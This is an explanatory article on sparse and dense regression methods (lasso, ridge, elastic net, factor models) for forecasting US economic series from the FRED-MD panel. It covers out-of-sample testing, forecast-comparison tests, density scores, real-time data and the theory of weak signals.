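# Lasso and other sparse regressions in economic forecasting: the out-of-sample evidence

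## What sparse regressions do and how economic forecasts are tested

Sparse regression methods, of which the lasso is the best known, predict one variable from a long list of candidate predictors and set most of the coefficients to exactly zero. Economists became interested in them because statistical agencies publish far more series than an ordinary regression can handle, and because a forecast based on five or six named series is easier to explain than one based on a hundred. Models with only a few non-zero coefficients are called sparse, while models that keep most or all of the predictors, usually with small coefficients, are called dense. Whether sparse models forecast the economy better than dense ones, or even better than a simple extrapolation of the variable's own past, has to be tested on data. Bayesian estimates of how many predictors matter rarely favour small models.

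An example task is to forecast, at the end of each month, the next month's growth in US industrial production (the Federal Reserve's index of output from factories, mines and utilities) using about 130 monthly series.

### The data: FRED-MD

Most work on this kind of problem in the United States uses FRED-MD, a free monthly dataset that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. McCracken and Ng (2015) introduced it in *FRED-MD* with 134 series starting in January 1959. Its coverage follows a collection that the economists James Stock and Mark Watson began in 1996 with 76 series and later enlarged. Before FRED-MD, researchers mostly assembled their own versions from a commercial database whose licence prohibited redistribution. Updating a version required judgement about renamed, redefined and discontinued series, so two people could produce different data from the same raw figures.

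The list shifts a little over time. The St. Louis Fed dropped seven business-survey series in June 2016 because, according to St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD*, the Institute for Supply Management had asked for their removal. The set held 128 series when McCracken and Ng (2021), in *FRED-QD*, presented its quarterly sibling. In June 2026 it held 126, covering 807 months up to March 2026, by the count in macroforecast's *FRED-MD*, a reference page for a forecasting software package:

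| Group | Series | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 | Industrial production |
| Labour market | 31 | Unemployment rate |
| Housing | 10 | Housing starts |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 10 | Retail sales |
| Money and credit | 13 | M2 money stock |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | Ten-year Treasury rate |
| Prices | 20 | Consumer price index |
| Stock market | 4 | S&P 500 |

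Many of these series trend upwards, which causes problems in a regression, so each column comes with a code for a transformation that removes the trend. Industrial production enters as the change in its logarithm, which is roughly its monthly percentage growth. The unemployment rate enters as its month-to-month change, and prices enter as the change in their inflation rate.

Some series in the panel begin late, and others have gaps. New orders for consumer goods start only in 1992. The consumer price index and the unemployment rate each lack a value for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the collection of that month's figures (O'Trakoun, 2025, *Phantom Figures*). Researchers either drop such series or fill in the missing values.

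Even with 800 months of data, a forecaster who tests a method on history has to make the first forecasts from far fewer. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) use 130 predictors from February 1960 onwards and make their first test forecast in January 1980, when they have about 240 months to learn from.

### Why ordinary least squares overfits

The obvious starting point is a linear regression of next month's growth on this month's values of all the predictors:

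$$y_{t+1} = a + \sum_{j=1}^{130} \beta_j x_{j,t} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors in past data. Suppose that none of the 130 predictors has any connection with next month's growth. Least squares will still match a good deal of random noise, because it has 130 coefficients to adjust. With 240 months of data, the regression will on average appear to explain 130/239, or 54 per cent, of the variance.

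That apparent fit does not carry over to new months, and it makes forecasts worse. If the predictors and the noise are normally distributed and independent from one month to the next, the mean squared error of the least-squares forecast is 238/108, or about 2.2, times that of a forecast that repeats the historical average. Adding last month's values of the same series as predictors makes 260 coefficients for 240 observations. Least squares then fits the past perfectly in infinitely many ways and provides no basis for choosing among them.

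Forecasting methods face a trade-off between bias and variance. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts: noise that no method can remove, the square of the method's systematic error (its bias), and the variance from estimating coefficients on a limited sample. Least squares has little bias but, with many predictors, a lot of variance. Shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, adds some bias but can remove much more variance.

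An older remedy keeps the best subset of predictors and drops the rest. The number of subsets doubles with each candidate predictor, so 20 predictors give just over a million subsets and 130 give about 10 to the power 39. Tibshirani (1996) pointed out in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* that subset selection is also unstable, since a small change in the data can produce a very different model. He designed the lasso to drop predictors as subset selection does while keeping the stability of smooth shrinkage.

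### Lasso, ridge regression and elastic net

All three methods keep the least-squares criterion and add a cost for large coefficients. Write $y_{t+1}$ for the target with its mean removed, and put every predictor on the same scale with mean zero. The lasso adds the sum of the absolute coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_t (y_{t+1} - x_t'\beta)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared coefficients:

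$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_t (y_{t+1} - x_t'\beta)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed, combines the two penalties:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_t (y_{t+1} - x_t'\beta)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\beta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero the lasso and ridge regression are ordinary least squares. As it grows without limit every coefficient goes to zero and the forecast becomes the historical average. (Much software writes the elastic net with a single $\lambda$ and a mixing weight $\alpha$. Readers should check which way round the weight runs: in the Stata package of Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019), in *lassopack*, a weight of one means the lasso, while in Zou and Hastie's own notation it means ridge regression.)

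Predictors need a common scale because the penalty depends on the size of each coefficient, which depends on the predictor's units. Measuring a series in thousands instead of millions makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller, so it would be penalized much less.

The difference between the penalties is easiest to see when the predictors are uncorrelated and each is scaled so that its squares sum to one, because each coefficient can then be estimated separately. If least squares gives the estimate $b$, the lasso minimises $(\beta - b)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$. For positive $b$, setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta = b - \lambda/2$, so the lasso subtracts a constant from the estimate. If $b$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, this formula would give a negative $\beta$, where it no longer applies, and the minimum is at exactly zero. Ridge regression minimises $(\beta - b)^2 + \lambda\beta^2$,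 which gives $\beta = b/(1+\lambda)$. This shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so a ridge coefficient is zero only if $b$ is zero.

With a lasso penalty of 2 and a ridge penalty of 1, four least-squares estimates change as follows:

| Least squares | Lasso | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |

The lasso leaves the largest coefficient bigger than ridge regression does and sets the two small ones to zero. Whether this helps the forecast depends on whether small estimates are mostly noise or mostly weak signals, meaning predictors that each explain very little but may be useful together.

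Applying both penalties would subtract 1 from each estimate and then halve the result. Zou and Hastie found that this double shrinkage usually predicted poorly, so their final version multiplies the coefficients by $1+\lambda_2$. With uncorrelated predictors, this version is identical to the lasso, so the elastic net can improve on it only when predictors are correlated. Macroeconomic predictors nearly always are correlated, and FRED-MD, for example, contains ten versions of the consumer price index.

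Ridge regression and the elastic net give two identical predictors equal coefficients. Under the lasso, any split of the total coefficient between them is equally good, including giving all of it to one, so the solution is not unique. When two predictors are very similar but not identical, the lasso tends to pick one, and small random variations in the sample can determine which. For the elastic net before rescaling, Zou and Hastie proved that the gap between two coefficients of the same sign, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the target, is at most $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictors. As $\rho$ approaches one, the gap shrinks to zero, and the two predictors tend to enter or leave the model together.

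These penalties can also be interpreted as Bayesian prior beliefs about the coefficients. Ridge regression gives the most probable coefficients under a normal prior centred on zero, and the lasso does the same under a prior with a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails.

### Choosing the penalty

A weaker penalty always fits past data better, so forecasters cannot use that fit to choose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. They usually choose it by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, fit the model on the rest with many values of $\lambda$, and keep the value that best predicts the part held back. K-fold cross-validation splits the sample into K blocks, commonly five to ten, and holds back each block in turn. Tibshirani used five. A common variation takes the largest penalty whose error lies within one standard deviation of the minimum, which gives a smaller model.

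Monthly economic data complicate this because neighbouring months resemble each other, so a model trained on March and May has an unfair advantage in predicting April. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2023), in *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting*, recommend leaving a gap on both sides of each held-back month. Another solution, which Ahrens and colleagues call rolling cross-validation, is to fit the model on the first stretch of months, predict the next one, add it to the sample, and repeat. In either case the forecaster has to compute the means and scales of the predictors from the training months only, or information from the held-back months leaks in.

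Formulas that penalize each extra coefficient take less computation. The standard ones are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. Under suitable conditions, the Bayesian criterion selects the true model in large samples if that model is among the candidates, while Akaike's comes closest to the smallest attainable prediction error. No criterion can do both, so a penalty that is good at finding the right predictors may not be good for forecasting.

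### Factor models and the autoregressive benchmark

Many of the 130 series rise and fall together over the business cycle, so a factor model can summarize much of their movement in a few common components. The forecaster usually estimates these by principal components, which are weighted averages of the series chosen to capture as much of their joint variation as possible, and then regresses the target on them. Every series contributes to every component, so none is dropped. As Ahrens and colleagues explain, ridge regression also works on the principal components, but it keeps the minor ones that a factor model discards and shrinks them the most.

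The autoregressive benchmark ignores the other series entirely and predicts a variable from its own recent values:

$$y_{t+1} = c + \phi_1 y_t + \dots + \phi_k y_{t-k+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

If $k$ is one and $\phi_1$ is 0.3, a month with growth one percentage point above average leads to a forecast 0.3 points above average. The model has only a few coefficients to estimate, which keeps its variance low. A method that uses 130 predictors but forecasts no better than this model has gained nothing from them, at least for that variable and period.

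### Testing a forecast

Forecasters test a method by simulating the forecasts it would have made in the past. For example, they fit the model on data up to January 1980, predict February, and record the error. They then refit the model on data up to February, predict March, and so on. These are one-step-ahead forecasts, but the same procedure works for horizons of three, six or twelve months.

Forecasters can move the sample forward in two ways. An expanding window adds each new month and drops none, so later forecasts use more data. A rolling window has a fixed length, say the latest 240 months, and drops the oldest month each time it adds a new one. Discarding older data raises the variance of the estimates but lets the coefficients adjust to changes in the economy.

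Forecasters need to choose settings such as the penalty on different years from those they use to judge the model. Chi and colleagues chose their settings, trying 40 penalty strengths, using forecasts for a validation period of 1980 to 1999, then kept them fixed and judged the models on the years from 2000. The errors for the validation period are misleadingly low, because the settings were chosen for working best in those years. The same bias arises when a researcher tries thirty methods on one test period and reports the winner, since nobody could have known beforehand which method would win.

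The most common summary of the errors is the root mean squared error (RMSE): square the errors, average them, take the square root. Dividing a method's figure by the benchmark's gives the relative RMSE, and a value below one means that the method did better. The out-of-sample R-squared presents the same comparison as a share:

$$R^2_{oos} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t^{\,method})^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t^{\,benchmark})^2}$$

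The out-of-sample R-squared equals one minus the square of the relative RMSE. A relative RMSE of 0.95 gives an out-of-sample R-squared of 9.75 per cent, and a relative RMSE of 1.05 gives minus 10.25 per cent. Unlike the ordinary R-squared, it can be negative. It also depends on the benchmark, so figures from studies with different benchmarks are not comparable.

A small gain in accuracy may be luck. The Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, addresses this by averaging the monthly differences between the two forecasts' squared errors and dividing that average by its standard error. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic, meaning that the standard error allows for months that are not independent of one another. If the average difference is 0.04 and its standard error is 0.03, the ratio is 1.33, which is below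 the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the data do not rule out equal accuracy.

Diebold later complained, in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, that he and Mariano had designed their test to compare forecasts but much of the literature uses it to compare models. This matters for sparse regressions because a regression on 130 predictors often contains the autoregressive benchmark as a special case. If the extra predictors are useless, the two forecasts become nearly identical in large samples. The average difference and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio, which is the test statistic, no longer follows the usual bell curve. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) works around this by adding a random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the statistic.

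### Density forecasts

A single-number forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A density forecast gives the whole probability distribution of, for example, next month's growth, which helps in assessing the risk of a slump. Judging it requires a score that compares the distribution with the value that occurred.

The log predictive score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step function that jumps from zero to one at the outcome $y$:

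$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz$$

A lower CRPS is better, and it has the same units as the variable being forecast. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

Suppose two forecasters both expect zero growth and use bell curves, A with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and B with one of 1. Their errors as point forecasts are identical whatever happens, yet their density scores differ:

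| Outcome | Log score, A | Log score, B | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 0.5 | −0.73 | −1.04 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Growth of 2.0 | −8.23 | −2.92 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

In the ordinary month, the narrower forecast A does slightly better on both measures. In the extreme month, A does worse on both, and the gap in the log score is very large because A gave almost no probability to an outcome four standard deviations from the mean. One such month can outweigh a dozen ordinary ones, so a ranking by average log score may depend on a few crisis months. The CRPS is much less sensitive to them.

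Some researchers forecast quantiles instead of assuming a bell curve. Chi and colleagues estimate seven, from the 5 per cent quantile (a level that growth should fall below one month in twenty) to the 95 per cent quantile, and score each with the pinball loss. For the 5 per cent quantile, an outcome one point below the forecast gives a loss of 0.95, and an outcome one point above it gives a loss of 0.05. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all possible quantiles.

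### Revised data and real-time data

Statistical agencies revise their figures as fuller information comes in, so the number for January 1990 in today's file may differ from the one a forecaster had in February 1990. A test that re-estimates the model month by month but takes every figure from today's file is often called a pseudo-out-of-sample test. A real-time test uses only the figures available at each forecast date, which economists call a data vintage. Babii and colleagues regard real-time testing as crucial for macroeconomic series, since revised figures contain information that arrived later.

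Publication delays add to the problem. A monthly series may appear a few days after the month ends or two months later, so the latest row of the table is always partly empty. A test on revised data usually treats that row as complete. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out both revisions and staggered releases, but they still call their test-period forecasts "fully real-time". Economists use the term loosely, so it helps to check whether a study used vintages.

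A real-time test takes more work. For each forecast date, the researcher loads that month's data vintage, transforms and rescales the series again, chooses the penalty, fits the model and makes the forecast. The researcher must also choose which published figure to score the forecast against, because a forecast of industrial production can score well against the first figure and badly against the figure after several revisions.

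The Philadelphia Fed put its real-time data set online in June 1999, with vintages going back to November 1965 (*Changes to the Real-Time Data Set*). The St. Louis Fed keeps a general archive of past releases (*Archival FRED*) and monthly vintages of FRED-MD, which begin only in August 1999 (*FRED-MD and FRED-QD*). A real-time test on the FRED-MD vintages therefore covers only three US recessions up to 2020, while a revised-data test that starts in January 1980 covers six.

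## Theory: when setting weak predictors to zero costs accuracy

Setting a small coefficient to zero removes its estimation noise, but also any real effect behind it. Dropping one weak predictor barely reduces forecast accuracy, but dropping fifty can reduce it more than the noise from estimating their coefficients would have.

### A worked example

This example again uses uncorrelated predictors, each with squared values that sum to one, but now there are 100 of them. The least-squares estimate of each coefficient equals the true effect $\mu$ plus normally distributed noise. Effects are measured in standard errors, so the noise has a variance of one. A conventional significance test would usually miss an effect of 0.5, which is half a standard error.

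Errors in the coefficients raise the forecast error in proportion to their squares, so the figure to compare is the average squared error per coefficient. Least squares always costs 1. Forecasting zero, which ignores every predictor, costs $\mu^2$. Ridge regression divides each estimate by $1+\lambda$ and costs

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2\mu^2$$

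where the term on the left is the noise that remains after shrinkage and the term on the right is the squared bias. If $S$ is the average of $\mu^2$ over all the predictors, the best penalty is $1/S$ and the cost is $S/(1+S)$. Ridge regression therefore does equally well however the predictors share out a given total signal.

Write $t$ for $\lambda/2$, the threshold below which the lasso sets an estimate to zero. With $\Phi$ and $\phi$ for the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard bell curve, the lasso costs

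$$(1+t^2)\,[1-\Phi(t-\mu)+\Phi(-t-\mu)] - (t+\mu)\,\phi(t-\mu) - (t-\mu)\,\phi(t+\mu) + \mu^2\,[\Phi(t-\mu)-\Phi(-t-\mu)]$$

This formula comes from *The Risk of Machine Learning* (Abadie and Kasy, 2017), which also gives one for the pretest rule. That rule keeps an estimate unchanged if it is larger than a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, as best-subset selection does when the predictors are uncorrelated.

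The table gives the lowest cost that each method can reach when the squared effects sum to 25, under three ways of dividing up that total:

| Method | 100 effects of 0.5 | 4 effects of 2.5, the rest zero | 1 effect of 5, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge regression | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lasso | 0.247 | 0.152 | 0.061 |
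| Pretest rule | 0.25 | 0.220 | 0.030 |

When every effect is 0.5, $S$ is 0.25 and the best ridge penalty is 4. Ridge regression then multiplies each estimate by 0.2, and its error is 0.04 from noise plus 0.16 from bias. The best lasso threshold is about 2.1, where the formula gives an error of 0.322 − 0.310 + 0.235 = 0.247. Only about six of the 100 estimates survive that threshold. A surviving coefficient is closer to the true effect than zero is only if it lies between 0 and 1, which is twice the true effect. A low threshold keeps too many estimates that noise has pushed far outside that range, and a high one sets almost every coefficient to zero.

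When four effects are 2.5 standard errors in size, the best threshold is about 1.6. The expected squared error is then 0.035 for each of the 96 useless predictors and 2.96 for each of the four useful ones, so the average is 0.96 × 0.035 + 0.04 × 2.96 = 0.152. The lasso beats ridge regression here even though it doesn't find the right model. On average it keeps about 14 predictors, of which three are real. It could hardly select predictors much more accurately, because the largest of the 96 pure-noise estimates is typically about 2.7 standard errors from zero, farther than the real effects.

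With 500 observations, a total of 25 corresponds to a true R-squared of 4.8 per cent. The best ridge regression then has an out-of-sample R-squared of about 0.95 per cent, measured against a forecast of zero. The best lasso has about 0.06 per cent if all the effects are 0.5 and 1.9 per cent if four effects are 2.5. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the best penalty, so real forecasts would do a little worse.

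Halving the four effects from 2.5 to 1.25 reverses the ranking of lasso and ridge regression. The loss in accuracy is now 0.0588 for the best ridge regression, 0.0614 for the best lasso and 0.0625 for forecasting zero. The model is as sparse as before, with 96 coefficients at exactly zero, so the reversal comes from the weaker effects.

### Why ridge regression gains from weak signals and the lasso does not

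That reversal is an instance of a general result in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* by Shen and Xiu (2025). The paper compares the forecast of zero with the Bayes forecast, which uses the true distribution of the coefficients and is therefore the best possible on average. It defines signals as weak if the ratio of the two forecasts' errors in estimating the predictable part of the target approaches one as the sample and the number of predictors grow. In the worked example, the ratio of ridge's error to the zero forecast's error is $1/(1+S)$, which also approaches one as $S$ shrinks.

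In their setting, the number of predictors grows at least in proportion to the number of observations. The predictors' combined explanatory power falls towards zero, but more slowly than the sample size to the power −1/3. Any share of the coefficients may be non-zero, and that share may shrink towards zero, so the setting includes very sparse models.

Because the ratio approaches one for every sensible method, Shen and Xiu study the difference between a method's error and that of the zero forecast, magnified so that it does not vanish. For ridge regression with all other constants set to one, the magnified difference is

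$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2} - \frac{2}{\lambda}$$

where a negative number means that ridge regression does better than zero. The best penalty is 1, which gives −1. Any penalty above 0.5 gives a negative number, so the forecaster can choose a penalty far from the best one and still gain, provided that it is not too weak. At a quarter of the best penalty the difference is +8, a loss eight times as large as the best possible gain. They also prove that K-fold cross-validation finds the best ridge penalty in large samples, if the observations are independent.

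For the lasso, the corresponding difference is never negative at any penalty. It approaches zero only as the penalty becomes strong enough to drop every predictor, which makes the lasso forecast the same as the zero forecast. In the worked example, if each of the 100 effects is 0.25, the best ridge regression improves on zero by 0.0037 per coefficient and the best lasso by less than a millionth. When effects are this small, an estimate large enough to pass the lasso's threshold is nearly all noise. Shen and Xiu attribute the lasso's losses mainly to the useless predictors it keeps. Dropping real predictors does not make it less accurate than the zero forecast, which leaves them out too.

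They also consider the sparsest case, a single non-zero coefficient. If that coefficient is small enough (with 500 observations, below a quarter of a standard error), the probability that any lasso penalty beats setting every coefficient to zero is at most one over the square root of the sample size. The probability that some ridge penalty does so is at least one half. This is a modest claim for ridge regression, because in this setting a strong enough ridge penalty beats zero coefficients whenever the estimate of the non-zero coefficient has the right sign, which the forecaster would not know.

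In practice some predictors are strong, such as recent values of the variable being forecast. For this case, Shen and Xiu leave a small set of strong predictors unpenalised and apply ridge regression to the variation those predictors leave unexplained. They prove that adding weak predictors this way still improves on using the strong ones alone. A forecaster could therefore keep the autoregressive benchmark and use ridge regression for the other 130 series.

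To check that the theorems describe samples of ordinary size, they simulated 1,000 datasets with 500 observations and 300 predictors for each of three settings. They drew the non-zero coefficients from a bell curve and chose every penalty by ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the median difference from the zero forecast, with the middle half of the results in brackets. Negative numbers are better:

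| True R-squared | Share of predictors that matter | Ridge regression | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | −0.501 (−0.992 to −0.129) | 0.000 (−0.127 to 0.521) |
| 5% | 80% | −0.541 (−0.918 to −0.169) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.975) |
| 50% | 20% | −0.300 (−0.375 to −0.233) | −0.414 (−0.508 to −0.331) |

At an R-squared of 5 per cent, ridge regression gains about as much when 20 per cent of the predictors matter as when 80 per cent do. With 20 per cent active, the lasso forecast was identical to the zero forecast in 360 of the 1,000 datasets, because cross-validation had chosen a penalty that dropped every predictor. At an R-squared of 50 per cent, again with 20 per cent active, the lasso forecasts more accurately than ridge.

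The scale of these numbers depends on the strength of the signal, so they are not comparable across R-squared levels. At an R-squared of 5 per cent, the ridge gain is only about 0.2 per cent of the target's variance. At an R-squared of 50 per cent, the lasso explains about 34 per cent of the variance and ridge regression about 25 per cent.

The same pattern appears in tree-based methods. At an R-squared of 5 per cent, random forests, which average many decision trees, used all 300 predictors and usually beat the zero forecast. Boosted trees, which add small trees one after another, used only 28 predictors on average and did not. Shen and Xiu suggest that boosting resembles the lasso in this respect, but they have no theorem for trees. On real data, ridge regression beat the lasso in five of their six economic datasets, all except US industrial production.

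Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, worked out how strong the effects in a sparse model must be before it helps to set coefficients to zero. They look for the method with the smallest worst-case error over all models with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients out of $p$ and a given average effect size. If the effects are small relative to their standard errors, that method is ridge regression, even though nearly all the true coefficients are zero. If the effects are larger than a standard error but smaller than about $\sqrt{\log(p/k)}$ standard errors, a version of the elastic net comes close to the smallest worst-case error and ridge regression no longer does. The familiar theory that favours the lasso and subset selection applies only to effects larger than that.

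With four useful predictors out of 100, $\sqrt{\log(p/k)}$ is 1.8. This is between the two effect sizes in the worked example, 1.25 and 2.5, which fits the reversal in the ranking. The boundary is exact only for very large problems, so it is a rough guide here.

### Common factors spread the signal over many predictors

The weak signals so far have been an assumption. The common movement of economic series gives a reason to expect them.

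Suppose that the target depends on one unobserved factor, and that each of $k$ predictors equals the factor plus its own independent noise. Let the factor and each noise term have a variance of one. The best linear forecast then gives every predictor the same coefficient, $1/(k+1)$, and leaves a share $1/(k+1)$ of the factor's variance unexplained. With 100 predictors, each coefficient is about 0.01 and about 1 per cent of the variance is unexplained. With five, 17 per cent is unexplained, because fewer predictors average out less of the noise.

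*Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* by Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023) proves, for a model with several factors, that as the factors become more visible across the panel, the sum of the squared coefficients falls to zero and the best linear forecast from the observed series becomes as good as a forecast from the true factors. In a sparse model with a few sizeable coefficients, that sum would stay above zero however many predictors the forecaster added.

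The proof assumes that the predictors are informative only through the factors. If the part of a series that the factors do not explain also helps to predict the target, the coefficients may be sparse. In the extreme case, the target is a copy of one predictor, which has a coefficient of one while all the others have zero. A series that measures almost the same thing as the target, or that moves ahead of it, could come close to this.

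The factor argument also explains why ridge regression and factor models often give similar forecasts. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, write each forecast as a weighted sum of the forecasts from the separate principal components. A factor model gives the first few components a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Ridge regression gives component $i$ the weight

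$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{d_i + \nu/T}$$

where $d_i$ is the variance of the component, $\nu$ the penalty and $T$ the number of observations. In the example with one factor and 100 predictors, the main component has a variance of 101 and each of the others has a variance of 1. If $\nu/T$ is 10, ridge regression gives the main component a weight of 0.91 and the others 0.09 each, so it behaves much like a one-factor model.

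De Mol and colleagues then let the numbers of predictors and observations both grow without limit. They show that the ridge forecast approaches the best linear forecast if the penalty grows in proportion to the number of predictors, and faster than the square root of the sample size but more slowly than the sample size itself. The best linear forecast approaches the forecast from the true factors, provided that the factors dominate the noise specific to each series. These results hold however far the number of predictors exceeds the number of observations. Every coefficient has to shrink as the panel grows, because each new series supplies some of the information that the forecast previously drew from the others.

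According to *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (2025), ridge and principal-component forecasts remain equivalent even when the factors affect the predictors less strongly, provided that the errors are uncorrelated over time and the predictors do not greatly outnumber the observations.

The lasso can also forecast well on such data, even though the best model is dense, if the predictors resemble each other closely enough. When the noise in each series has a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, five predictors leave only 2 per cent of the factor's variance unexplained. De Mol and colleagues use this similarity among predictors to explain why their lasso forecasts of US industrial production and inflation, which used few predictors, were highly correlated with factor forecasts.

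Factor models and ridge regression fail when the target depends on a minor component, because a factor model gives that component no weight and ridge regression gives it very little. The lasso chooses predictors by how well they predict the particular target, so it can still find the relevant series.

### Where the lasso has the advantage

The standard theorems in favour of the lasso need the true model to be sparse, or nearly so. The lasso's forecast error approaches the minimum if $s\log p/n$ goes to zero, where $s$ is the number of non-zero coefficients, $p$ the number of predictors and $n$ the number of observations. With 130 predictors and 240 months, the expression is 0.08 if four predictors matter and about 1 if fifty do. There is no fixed cut-off, but fifty is clearly too many. (Whether a model counts as sparse can also depend on how the researcher codes the variables.)

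The theorems usually also need a restricted eigenvalue condition. It rules out cases where a few predictors nearly duplicate some combination of others, because their effects could not then be separated. Economic panels come close to violating this condition. Near-duplicates harm the choice of predictors more than they harm forecasts, because a near-duplicate forecasts almost as well as the original.

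Even if both conditions hold, the guarantee may be of little use in a small sample. For very large problems, the smallest worst-case error in a sparse model is about $2k\log(p/k)$ in units of the sampling variance, and reaching it takes a combination of the lasso and best-subset selection. With four useful predictors out of 100, this error is about 26. In the worked example, the error is 25 in the same units when forecasting zero and 15 with the best lasso. The theoretical rate is therefore too coarse to show which method a forecaster should use.

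Abadie and Kasy compare ridge regression, the lasso and the pretest rule, assuming that some share of the true effects is exactly zero and that the rest follow a normal distribution. They compute the lowest error each method can achieve as that share and the distribution's mean and spread vary. Ridge regression is best if no true effects are zero, or if many are zero but the others lie close to zero. The pretest rule is best if the non-zero effects are far from zero. The lasso is best between those extremes, and they call its performance "particularly robust" because it is never far from the best method over the range they study.

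With a threshold of 1.6 standard errors, the lasso's expected squared error on any one coefficient is at most 3.56 times the sampling variance of the unpenalized estimate, however large the true effect. Ridge regression that multiplies every estimate by 0.2 has an expected squared error of about 64 times that variance when the true effect is 10 standard errors, so one strong predictor requires a weaker penalty on all the others.

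The robustness result is compatible with the lasso's failure under weak signals. When all the effects are close to zero, every method with a well-chosen penalty has low estimation error, and the lasso's shortfall is small in absolute terms. That small difference may be the only gain available to a forecaster of growth or inflation. Abadie and Kasy also assume separate, unrelated effects, which leaves out the common factors in a macroeconomic panel.

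A different method had the lowest estimated error in each of their three applications outside forecasting. Ridge regression did best for the effects of neighbourhoods on children's later incomes, the pretest rule for the response of arms companies' share prices to changes in conflicts, and the lasso for a flexible wage equation.

Best-subset selection is more sensitive to weak signals than the lasso, because it also searches the data for predictors but does not shrink the coefficients it keeps. If no predictor has any effect and the forecaster asks for the best five, the procedure returns the five that fit the noise best, which give the worst forecasts of any five. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) illustrates this with 40 observations and 60 predictors, of which five matter. When the signal had half the variance of the noise, subset selection forecast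 poorly and ridge regression seemed to be the most accurate. When the signal was strong, subset selection forecast best. The best lasso models kept between 11 and 20 predictors on average, two to four times the true number.

Adding a shrinkage penalty to subset selection recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the models were still smaller than the lasso's. In the theory of Ghosh and colleagues, when signals are weak or moderate, the worst-case error of subset selection without shrinkage is many times the smallest possible worst-case error, and the ratio grows without limit.

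The lasso has the opposite weakness, because it shrinks even strong signals. In the worked example with a single effect of 5, it shrinks that effect by about 2, which accounts for most of its 0.061 loss of accuracy. The pretest rule doesn't shrink the effect and loses half as much accuracy. Some of the lasso's error is avoidable even in sparse models. In simulations for *Prediction Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression* (2026), a ridge-type refinement of the lasso estimates lowered the prediction loss in all 1,000 runs, in both designs and at every penalty level.

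### Can predictors that are pure noise help?

If signals are spread thinly across many predictors, it makes sense to keep the weak ones. Liao and colleagues even recommend adding predictors that are random numbers. They estimate the coefficients with minimum-norm regression, which uses no penalty. When predictors outnumber observations, many sets of coefficients can fit the past data perfectly, and this method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty falls to zero.

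Random predictors help because they act as a hidden ridge penalty. Let $X_I$ be the matrix of real predictors, with one row per observation, and $X_N$ the matrix of random ones. When the two together have more columns than rows, the minimum-norm coefficients on the real predictors are

$$X_I'(X_I X_I' + X_N X_N')^{-1}y$$

Ridge regression on the real predictors alone gives the same expression with $\lambda$ times the identity matrix in place of $X_N X_N'$. If the random numbers have a variance of one, the average of $X_N X_N'$ is the identity matrix times the number of random columns. Adding 400 random columns therefore works roughly like a ridge penalty of 400. The forecaster repeats the procedure with new random numbers, discards the coefficients on the random columns each time, and averages the forecasts.

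Liao and colleagues prove that with enough predictors this forecast becomes as accurate as one based on the true factors. They also show that a forecaster who knows exactly which predictors are informative, and fits them without a penalty, does not reach that accuracy if the number of informative predictors is proportional to the sample size. This is an argument against selection without shrinkage. A ridge penalty on the informative predictors would also reduce the error. In simulations with 100 observations and 200 or 300 informative predictors, the noise method's mean squared error was 0.4 to 3 per cent lower than that of ridge regression on the same predictors.

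The gap was larger in their test on US inflation, which used 102 FRED-MD series and ten-year rolling windows on revised data. With about 420 random predictors added, the mean squared error was 0.98, compared with 1.10 for both ridge regression and the lasso. They tuned the number of random predictors on successive past windows but chose the ridge and lasso penalties by five-fold cross-validation, so the tuning may explain some of the difference.

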